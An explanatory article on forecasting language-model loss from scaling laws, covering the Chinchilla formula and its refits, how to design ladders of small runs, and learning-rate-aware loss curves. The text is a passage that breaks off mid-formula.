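# Short-Range Forecasts of AI Training Loss and Benchmark Scores from Scaling Laws

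## What is being forecast, and what is a scaling law?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates how well a language model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. Developers train a set of small models, fit the formula to the results and extend the curve to estimate how well a much larger model will do before they train it. These short-range forecasts cover the next training run or the rest of the current one, typically within a few factors of ten in computing power, and assume that the training method stays almost unchanged.

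### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a stretch of text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens roughly match words, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title whose 12 words become 27 tokens.

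Pretraining is the first stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The result is a base model, which later stages (post-training) teach to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Loss forecasts are about the base model.

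The score for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Researchers often call this surprise and measure it in nats. A probability of 0.4 gives a surprise of −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. A probability of 0.9 gives 0.11 nats, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 1 gives zero. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, and lower is better. For a three-token passage with probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 1.11 nats per token.

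Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so it is the same measurement on another scale. A loss of 1.11 is a perplexity of about 3, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among three equally likely tokens. Some authors therefore write "log-perplexity" where others write "loss".

Developers usually measure loss on held-out text, which they exclude from training so that a model cannot score well by memorising it. When there is enough text that the model sees each passage only once, training loss is nearly as good a measure, since every passage is new when the model reaches it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) used a smoothed training loss for that reason.

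A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the text it was measured on and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, but the first model's tokenizer cuts it into twice as many tokens. The total loss is the same, so the first model's loss per token is half the second's. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer.

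### Parameters, training tokens and compute

A parameter is a single number inside the neural network that training adjusts. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. The number of training tokens, D, measures how much text the model has processed. Compute, C, is the total count of arithmetic operations in training, and for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule ties the three together:

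C ≈ 6 × N × D

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the six by counting operations. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs two more calculations of the same size, one for the parameters and one to carry the error signal to earlier layers, so it adds four operations and brings the total to six.

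Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, so the rule puts its compute at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule is approximate. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the actual figure at 5.76 × 10²³. The rule omits, among other things, the part of the compute that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. An error of that size matters little on a curve that covers many factors of ten.

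### A power law with a floor

The simplest scaling law gives loss as a function of compute alone:

L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, which the fit predicts would remain even with unlimited size, text and compute. Some loss has to remain because no reader can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The other term is the reducible loss. The constant k sets how large it is at one unit of compute, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. In a power law, multiplying the compute by a given factor multiplies the reducible loss by the same fraction from any starting point.

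Invented constants make the behaviour easier to see. Take E = 1, k = 1 and γ = 0.1:

| Compute (relative) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Total loss compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.000 | |
| 10 | 0.794 | 1.794 | 89.7% |
| 100 | 0.631 | 1.631 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 1.501 | 92.0% |

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to 79.4% of its previous value. The total loss falls by a smaller proportion each time, because the floor E makes up more of it. Researchers often plot such data with logarithms on both axes, because a pure power law then becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend. Here log(L − E) = log k − γ·log C, so L − E plots as a straight line with slope −γ. L itself plots as a curve that flattens as it approaches E.

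Forecasts that ignore the floor are too optimistic. A straight line through the logarithms of the first two total losses in the table gives a forecast of 1.444 at a compute of 1,000, where the true loss is 1.501. Reaching 1.444 on this curve takes a compute of about 3,300, or 3.3 times as much. This factor is the compute equivalent of the error, meaning the difference in loss expressed as the extra compute needed to produce it. Exponents in language modelling are small, so even slight differences in loss often correspond to large differences in compute.

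### Where the laws came from

The first broad evidence came from researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of each training set, each about twice as large as the one before. At each size, they searched for the best model and recorded its error on held-out data. The project took roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law of the amount of data.

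For models that predicted words, the exponent was about −0.066 in two quite different network designs. Better designs and training methods lowered the whole curve without changing its slope. Earlier theoretical work had mostly derived exponents of −0.5 or −1, so real models improved far more slowly with extra data than theorists had expected. At the measured exponent, ignoring any floor on the loss, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text.

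Hestness and colleagues also sketched the full shape of such a curve. At first the model has too little data to do better than guess. Its error then follows the power law and finally levels off at an irreducible error. They reached that last region only on toy problems.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, extended the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was the limiting factor. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. When compute was divided well between model size and data, its exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The network's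 shape mattered much less than its size, and varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas had no constant term to set a floor on the loss. They knew that a floor must exist, since natural language is not fully predictable, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching it. Later the same year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added the constant in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* and tested it on images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted it as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability.

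The data determined the floor much better in some domains than in others. For tiny 8-by-8-pixel images, a fit against model size put it at 3.12 nats per token and a fit against compute at 3.13. For mathematics problems, the same two methods gave 0.28 and 0.14, a discrepancy that Henighan and colleagues thought might come from one of their training settings. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate even with results from the largest models then in existence. The losses of small models are far above the floor, where curves with low and high floors can fit almost equally well. Hoffmann and colleagues later kept the floor and split the reducible loss into one term for parameters and another for training tokens.

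*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it remains unclear why loss follows a power law. Explanations exist for some simpler measures of error, but they do not carry over easily to cross-entropy. Scaling laws are patterns that people have observed over a wide range, and a forecast relies on the pattern continuing a little further.

### Four kinds of forecast

People use the word "forecast" for several different extrapolations, and not all of them rest on a scaling law.

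Forecasting a large run from small ones relies entirely on a scaling law. Developers train a ladder, a series of small models on one recipe, then fit a formula to their final losses and use it to predict the loss at the target run's compute. The recipe is everything about training except scale, such as the data mix, tokenizer and network design. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known public example. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, its developers forecast its final loss on OpenAI's own code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much compute.

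A forecast can also use the early steps of a training run to predict its final loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial period, a model's loss falls as a power law in the number of training steps, so the early part of the curve gives a rough idea of where the run will finish. The data for such a forecast come from one model at successive steps rather than from many finished models of different sizes. The two kinds of data cannot be freely combined, because developers normally make smaller adjustments to the model as a run nears its planned end, which lowers the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the loss measured partway through a long run is therefore higher than the loss of the same model in a run planned to stop at that point.

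Using loss to predict a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of test questions or tasks, requires a separate fit. If the model does not exist yet, its loss must first be forecast from a scaling law, and any error in that forecast carries over to the score. The score need not change in proportion to the loss. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared training loss with loss on other texts and on question sets. For models trained on ordinary prose, each further improvement in training loss brought smaller and smaller gains on computer code, but growing gains on several question-answering sets. Some forecasters instead fit the score directly against compute, as OpenAI did for a set of Python programming problems.

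The fourth method plots results by release date and extends the trend. It does not use a scaling law, because the fit includes neither compute nor recipe. It assumes that whatever mix of larger computers and better methods drove past progress will continue at the same rate. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models since GPT-3.5, which can be used for this kind of forecast.

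### Why developers want forecasts

The first reason is cost. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters often costs millions of dollars, and developers can usually afford to do it only once, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Developers therefore compare recipes on small models and use fitted curves to predict which will work best at full size. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with over 400 small models. Their curves implied that, with the compute used for Gopher, a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text would have performed better. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. Baidu's researchers also saw a use for predictable curves in planning hardware, since they show roughly how much computing a given accuracy will require.

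Forecasts also help people find faults, since a run that drifts above its expected curve may have a problem in its data, settings or code. When Hestness and colleagues saw their language models begin to miss the power law on larger subsets of the data, they searched the training settings again, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast similarly served as a check on the company's training software.

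The remaining use of these forecasts is as a warning. OpenAI argued in 2023 that having some idea of a model's abilities before training it can improve decisions about safety and release. In 2026 it proposed that developers agree on limits, partly expressed in perplexity, that none of them would cross until methods for monitoring AI had improved. But loss alone gives only a vague warning, because it doesn't correspond to any particular task. According to OpenAI, it was not at all clear beforehand that strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would emerge once losses fell below 0.8.

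## How is the loss of a large run forecast from small ones?

Most published forecasts of a large run's loss from a series of small runs still follow the procedure that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla in 2022. Later refits of the same data by other researchers show how much a forecast depends on the details of the fit.

### Training the ladder

A ladder of small runs has to vary both model size and amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs, they trained each model size for four different lengths. In the other, they trained a range of sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, giving larger models less text to keep the total compute the same. At a fixed budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, because very small models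 lack the capacity to use all their text and very large ones get too little.

Even with a fixed recipe, models of different sizes need different settings, because the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the best batch size (how much text goes into a step) change with scale. If developers copied the settings tuned for one model to the others, they would mistake the results of bad tuning for an effect of size. In *Skaling*, a Meta study, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) therefore set both using formulas based on the model's size, with the learning rate also depending on the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule for lowering the learning rate to the length of each run, because loss got noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run.

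Each finished run gives one data point with a model size, a token count and a loss. Meta's study measured the loss on a held-out set with the same mix of text as the training data.

### The formula and the fit

The Chinchilla formula gives loss as a function of parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, as before. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%. Because the formula adds the penalties, it assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models.

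Hoffmann and colleagues had some theoretical reason to expect this shape. Results for simple two-layer networks suggest that the size penalty falls as 1/N^0.5, and results on step-by-step training suggest that the text penalty falls no faster than 1/D^0.5. The team measured exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text, so both penalties fall more slowly than an exponent of 0.5 would give.

A fitting program then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. It compares the logarithms of the losses, so a 1% error counts the same whether the loss is high or low. To keep a few odd runs from dominating the result, it uses the Huber loss, which squares errors below about 0.1% and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that with a higher threshold, the formula matched the small runs too closely and predicted the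 large ones poorly. Because the program can settle on constants that are better than any nearby set but not the best overall, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations and kept the best result.

*(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) found that the equation, the training setup and the optimization method all vary between studies, and that each can change the fitted law. Instead of fitting the full formula, a popular shortcut fits a parabola to each valley and then a power law through the lowest points. Real valleys are not exactly parabolas, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows with noise-free simulations that this biases the exponents. The paper's alternative searches only over α and β, because ordinary linear regression gives the best E, A and B for any choice of those two.

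Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs in the ladder and measuring how much the constants vary. The spread reflects noise in the individual runs, but resampling does not reveal whether the formula is wrong at large scale.

### Dividing compute between size and text

The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute, which is what Hoffmann and colleagues mainly wanted from it. Compute is roughly C = 6ND, so choosing N fixes D at C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves a function of N alone:

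L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the lowest point the slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by N gives a simple condition:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Each side is a penalty multiplied by its own exponent. A developer should therefore enlarge the model until a 1% increase in size lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in text. Solving for N and D gives

N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

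If α and β are equal, model size and the amount of training text should both grow as the square root of compute, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant. All three of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gave results close to this. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that model size should grow much faster than text, mostly because the two teams trained their models and counted parameters and compute differently.

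When compute is split this way, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β), so the formula in N and D reduces to L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ). For the constants discussed below, γ is between 0.15 and 0.18, so ten times the compute removes 30% to 34% of the reducible loss.

### Two fits to the same experiments

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to reproduce the Chinchilla fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They left out five runs trained on very little text for their model size and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

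| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The unrounded constants come from comments in the original paper's source files. Rounding the exponents matters because the formula applies them to very large numbers. At 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 for β instead of 0.2849 makes the text penalty about 13% too large. Rounding accounted for most of the mismatch between the printed formula and the data.

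The unrounded constants still fitted significantly worse than the refit because of a flaw in the fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Averaging does not change which constants are best, but it makes the result hundreds of times smaller. The program stops when further improvements look negligible, so it stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation.

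The same flaw made the original confidence intervals far too narrow, because the resampled fits also stopped early and all ended near where they had started. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent that governs the growth of the best model size, β/(α+β), between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide from their 240 runs. Precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, so matching the original interval would have taken about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000.

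The two fits imply different splits of compute between parameters and training tokens. For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the unrounded original constants imply a model of 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. That ratio rises slowly with compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues quote about 70. The refit implies 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter, which is close to the 20 that Chinchilla used. Hoffmann and colleagues had taken the ratio of 20 largely from their other two methods, which did not share the flaw, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that their recommended split is still sound.

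The loss is also quite flat near its minimum. Under the refit, the 41-billion-parameter model would have a loss only 0.003 nats higher than Chinchilla's. The value of E matters much more for the forecast.

### The worked extrapolation

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.690 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 with the printed constants and 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 with the refitted ones. The table shows the same calculation for a much smaller model, for one with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens (and so 100 times its compute), and for unlimited scale.

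| Parameters and tokens | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion and 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At a billion parameters, well inside the range of the ladder, the unrounded original and the refit agree to within a thousandth of a nat. The original has a low floor, E, and a reducible loss of 0.84, while the refit has a floor 0.12 higher and a reducible loss of 0.71. These differences cancel because both fits had to match the same measurements. At larger scales the reducible losses shrink, to only 0.11 and 0.07 at 700 billion parameters, and the difference between them can no longer fully offset the difference between the floors. The gap between the two forecasts therefore widens, approaching the difference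 in E as scale grows without limit.

The extrapolation factor is the target run's compute divided by that of the largest run in the fit. The largest run that Epoch AI recovered used about 1.3 × 10²² operations, so the factor is 45 for Chinchilla and about 4,500 for the larger model.

For the larger model, the two forecasts differ by 0.08 nats, which corresponds to a large difference in compute. Reaching a loss of 1.89 takes 100 times Chinchilla's compute under the refit, but about three times under the unrounded original constants. The original forecast of 1.81 is slightly below the refit's floor, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would reach that loss with this recipe.

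### Why the floor is hard to locate

The losses of the Chinchilla scaling runs are too far above the irreducible loss, E, for E to be estimated precisely. Henighan and colleagues had the same problem with language. According to the refit, even the largest Chinchilla runs were about 0.3 nats above E.

Estimates of E from the Chinchilla runs vary widely. The original fit gave 1.69, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. When they put back the five runs they had left out, E rose to 1.89, and B went from about 2,100 to 12,500 with a standard error of more than 60,000. Those constants give a loss of about 2.01 at Chinchilla's scale and 1.94 for the model ten times larger. Five low-compute runs out of 245 can therefore move the forecast for the larger model by about 0.05 nats. Videau and colleagues fitted the same formula to the same runs with a higher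 Huber threshold and got an E of 1.91.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how wide this range of possible answers is. They ran the standard fitting method on four published ladders, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other sets of constants that fitted each ladder at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

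Part of that spread came from poor optimization, since the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But a better search does not remove the problem, because in an artificial ladder with a single measure of scale, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei suggest reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest fitting error that any point in a box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain a near-best fit and splits the rest into smaller ones. The remaining boxes give guaranteed upper and lower limits on the forecast. For a formula with three constants, each limit takes under a minute to compute. For the five-constant Chinchilla formula, guaranteed limits at the required precision took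 too much computation, so the ranges for the four real ladders come from an ordinary search and may be too narrow.

Leaving E out of the formula makes forecasts less accurate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that fits without it badly underestimate the exponents. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law without the floor E to the smaller models in Pythia, a public family of language models. The fit predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model.

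### How many small runs, and which ones

The Chinchilla ladder had hundreds of runs, but most teams can train far fewer. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) studied how few are enough for a forecast. They collected the published losses of 485 models from more than 40 families. A family is a set of models that share a recipe and differ only in size and amount of training text. They then fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Each time, they set aside the largest models in a family, fitted the Chinchilla formula to some or all of the others and compared its predictions with the largest models' actual losses.

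The best fits typically had an error of about 4%. Choshen and colleagues consider that close to the lowest error achievable, because the loss of a single design can vary by up to 3.5% between runs that differ only in their random starting point. They think forecasts with errors of up to 20% can still be useful for choosing between very different designs. A baseline that assumes the large model will do no better than the best small one had an average error of 18%.

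A 4% error is large for a forecast of a frontier model's loss. At Chinchilla's scale it is 0.08 nats, which is half of the remaining reducible loss under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. Lowering the loss by that much would take about 50 times the compute.

Their advice on the ladder itself is fairly specific:

- Five models are a safe minimum, and they can be small. For the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to bring the error under 10%.
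- More models are often better than bigger ones. One unlucky run can spoil a small ladder, as a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did, and cross-validation (checking the fit on runs left out of it) failed to identify the culprit.
- Models closer in size to the target generally help, but the effect is weak. Some Pythia forecasts were still reliable for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit.
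- Losses recorded during each run should go into the fit along with the final ones. Final losses alone gave much worse forecasts.
- Losses from the first 10 billion tokens of each run should stay out, because early training is erratic. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, this step cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

Losses measured partway through a run are biased upward, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, but Choshen and colleagues accept this bias to get many more data points. They aimed to reduce errors to a few percent. A team that needs accuracy to hundredths of a nat has more reason to use only finished runs with matched schedules.

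Forecasters with a very small budget can also reuse constants from earlier work. Choshen and colleagues took the size constants A and α from another team's study and fitted only the remaining three. For the OLMo family, the losses of 1-billion-parameter models then predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. The method worked badly for OPT, where forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when based on an 8.7-billion-parameter model and by 15% when based on a 30-billion-parameter one.

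The five constants do not vary independently. Across families, A rises with α and B rises with β so regularly that three combinations of the constants account for 99.5% of the variation. This helps explain why such different sets of constants can fit the same ladder.

### Formulas proposed since 2025

Much recent work has examined the assumption that model size and the amount of training text affect loss separately. Chinchilla's formula uses the same data term for models of all sizes, so it captures only the average effect of extra text. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced Farseer, a formula in which the benefit of extra text depends on the model's size. Farseer has nine constants, while Chinchilla's formula has five.

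Videau and colleagues proposed a smaller change, which adds a single exponent k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, a larger model gains more than a smaller one from the same extra text. Before choosing a formula, they checked for this effect by estimating slopes directly from 404 published Farseer runs. Increasing model size and text together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, which a formula that adds two independent penalties cannot reproduce. Fitting k to those runs and to 134 of their own gave values between 0.31 and 0.45.

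The gain is largest for models trained on an unusually large or small amount of text for their size. On the Farseer runs, the average error fell from 1.5% to 0.5% for models larger than any in the fit, and from 2.0% to 0.9% for longer training runs. For the few runs that were both larger and longer than those in the fit, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's data but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on Farseer's.

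On the Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in how teams tune their runs may explain part of this. A team would have to check whether its own training recipe shows the effect before relying on the extra exponent.

The formula also allows a ladder that uses less compute. On a full grid of model sizes and token counts, the few runs that combine the largest models with the most text use most of the compute. Videau and colleagues kept only two edges of the grid, which form an L-shape. One edge has small models trained on varying amounts of text, and the other has models of varying sizes trained briefly. The L-shape took about a tenth of the full grid's compute on the Farseer runs and a fifth on their own runs. The new formula fitted to the L-shape still extrapolated better than Chinchilla's formula fitted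 to the full grid. Chinchilla's formula did much worse when fitted to the L-shape, with errors of up to 15% on the largest runs.

The choice of formula also changes the estimated best split of compute between model size and training data. The condition for the best split has the same form in both formulas, since raising the sum to a power does not move its lowest point, but the fitted constants differ. For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about ten times beyond the Farseer data, the best split is about 380 tokens per parameter under Chinchilla's formula, but between 20 and 40 under both the new formula and the directly estimated slopes.

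Adding the exponent k does not determine the value of E, the loss floor. When k was free to vary, E fell from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs and from 1.91 to 1.85 on the Chinchilla runs. Videau and colleagues do not take the 0.03 as evidence that the floor is almost zero. With k below 1, the penalties shrink more slowly at large scale, and the fit can compensate with a lower floor.

One outside test offers some confirmation. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), from a European project to build open language models, fitted both formulas without using its 1.7-billion-parameter models and then predicted their losses. The coupled formula did substantially better, with a typical error of 0.0056, but this was a short extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula to the Chinchilla runs that used less compute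 and predicted the losses of those that used more. The formula's error grew as the gap in compute widened. The paper proposes a different loss model, based on a simplified mathematical description of noisy training.

Two other proposals replace the fixed formula with a neural network. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* recommends training one to predict loss from N and D, because the Chinchilla formula fitted its data poorly compared with standard machine-learning methods. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) uses the full list of training settings as input, so it can also predict the loss of badly tuned runs. The drawback is that a flexible network may not continue a trend sensibly beyond the data it was trained on.

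Developers who have already chosen a ratio of tokens to parameters can use a simpler method. Videau and colleagues grouped the Farseer runs by ratio and predicted the eight runs that used the most compute in each group from those that used less. For ratios of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, fitting L = E + k·C^(−γ) separately to each ratio gave an average error of 0.77%. The coupled formula, fitted once to all the groups together, had an error of 0.88%, and Chinchilla's formula had one of 3.47%. Each simple law applies to a single ratio, but it has only three constants to fit.

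A formula with fewer constants can also give more reliable forecasts from a small ladder. In its Pythia test, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted formulas with two, three and five constants to five small models. The average error on those five models was 4.7% with two constants, 2.7% with three and 2.1% with five, but the three-constant formula was the most accurate on the larger models left out of the fit.

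## How is the end of a run forecast from its beginning?

Once a training run is past its erratic early phase, its loss falls along a smooth, flattening curve. Extending this curve by eye usually gives a wrong forecast, because developers change the learning rate during the run and the loss responds to the change.

### Why loss drops near the end

A learning-rate schedule sets the size of the updates at every step. Most schedules start with a short warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate gradually over the rest of the run. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds it at the peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, often over the last 10% to 20% of steps. Lowering the rate is called annealing or decay.

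Loss falls much faster during annealing, when the learning rate is lowered, than before it. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to going down a slide while swinging from one side wall to the other. The descent is the slow power-law improvement from more training. The swings come from updates that are too large, and they keep the model above the lowest point it could reach. Annealing makes the updates smaller, which narrows the swings and lowers the loss.

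The swings explain the bias that Hoffmann and colleagues found in checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the middle of a run. A forecast is too high if it extends the flat stretch before annealing and too low if it extends the steep stretch at the end. Cosine schedules have the same problem less visibly, because at any step before the end, the learning rate has fallen less than it would have in a run planned to stop there.

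The simplest remedy is to use only the final losses of runs whose schedules have the same shape, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. For example, Marin's *About Delphi*, which documents a family of models from an open research project, describes a schedule that spends the first 10% of steps on warmup and the last 20% on a linear decay to zero. But a method that uses only final losses cannot forecast the end of a run that is still going.

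### Adding the learning rate to the formula

Tissue and colleagues give the loss at any step s of a run as

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

L₀ plays the role of the floor E for a model of fixed size. S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, and it replaces the number of training tokens in the usual power law. A step at half the learning rate therefore counts as half a step. S₂, the annealing area, measures how much the rate has come down:

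mᵢ = λ·mᵢ₋₁ + (ηᵢ₋₁ − ηᵢ) and S₂ = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₛ

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, and λ is a constant that Tissue and colleagues set to 0.999. Each cut in the learning rate adds to m, and this contribution fades over about 1,000 steps, so the cut keeps lowering the predicted loss for a while after it happens. They added this delay because, when they lowered the rate and then raised it again in experiments, the loss kept falling for some time after the rate began to rise. They suspected the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the updates, because it also averages over past steps. But changing one of its averaging settings made almost no difference, and they did not find the cause.

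The inputs are the learning rate at every step and the loss curves of one or two short runs, from which a fitting program finds L₀, A, C and α. For a model with 594 million parameters, a fit to two runs of 20,000 steps gave

L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

The table applies this formula to a run with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, as in their experiments. In the annealed runs, the rate falls linearly to zero over the last 10% of steps.

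| Run | S₁ | S₂ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54,000 steps, no annealing | 10.8 | 0 | 2.744 |
| 54,000 steps, annealed | 10.3 | 0.163 | 2.680 |
| 60,000 steps, no annealing | 12.0 | 0 | 2.737 |
| 60,000 steps, annealed | 11.4 | 0.167 | 2.672 |

Extending the loss curve from step 54,000 to step 60,000 would give a forecast of 2.737, which is 0.065 nats above the actual loss of 2.672. At a constant learning rate, the run would need about 315,000 steps to reach 2.672, more than five times as many as it took.

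Tissue and colleagues then predicted the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs with schedules that they had not used in the fit. The schedules included WSD and a cyclic one, in which the rate rises and falls repeatedly. The mean error was about 0.2%, or 0.005 nats at these losses. They also reported good predictions for a run ten times longer than those in the fit, which trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

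One weakness is that S₂ can keep growing when the learning rate is almost zero and the model has practically stopped changing. Adding a term to prevent this did not improve the fit to their data, so they kept the simpler version.

A more serious difficulty for a live run is that C has no effect until annealing starts. S₂ is zero while the learning rate is constant, so any value of C fits the data equally well. A team in the middle of a WSD run must therefore get C from a shorter run that has finished, or copy a checkpoint and anneal the copy, which measures the drop directly but requires some extra training.

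### A slower response to each cut

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, examined the delay more closely. They trained a model at a constant learning rate for 8,000 steps, cut the rate sharply and compared the loss with that of a run kept at the higher rate. They matched the runs at points where their learning rates had summed to the same total, not at the same step. The gap in loss grew from zero to about 0.09 nats and then levelled off. In Tissue and colleagues' formula, the effect of a cut approaches its limit exponentially, but the measured gap kept growing slowly for longer, and a power law fitted it better.

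Their formula gives each cut its own power law:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S₁(t)^(−α) − LD(t)

LD(t) = Σₖ B·(ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ)·[1 − (C·ηₖ^(−γ)·Sₖ(t) + 1)^(−β)]

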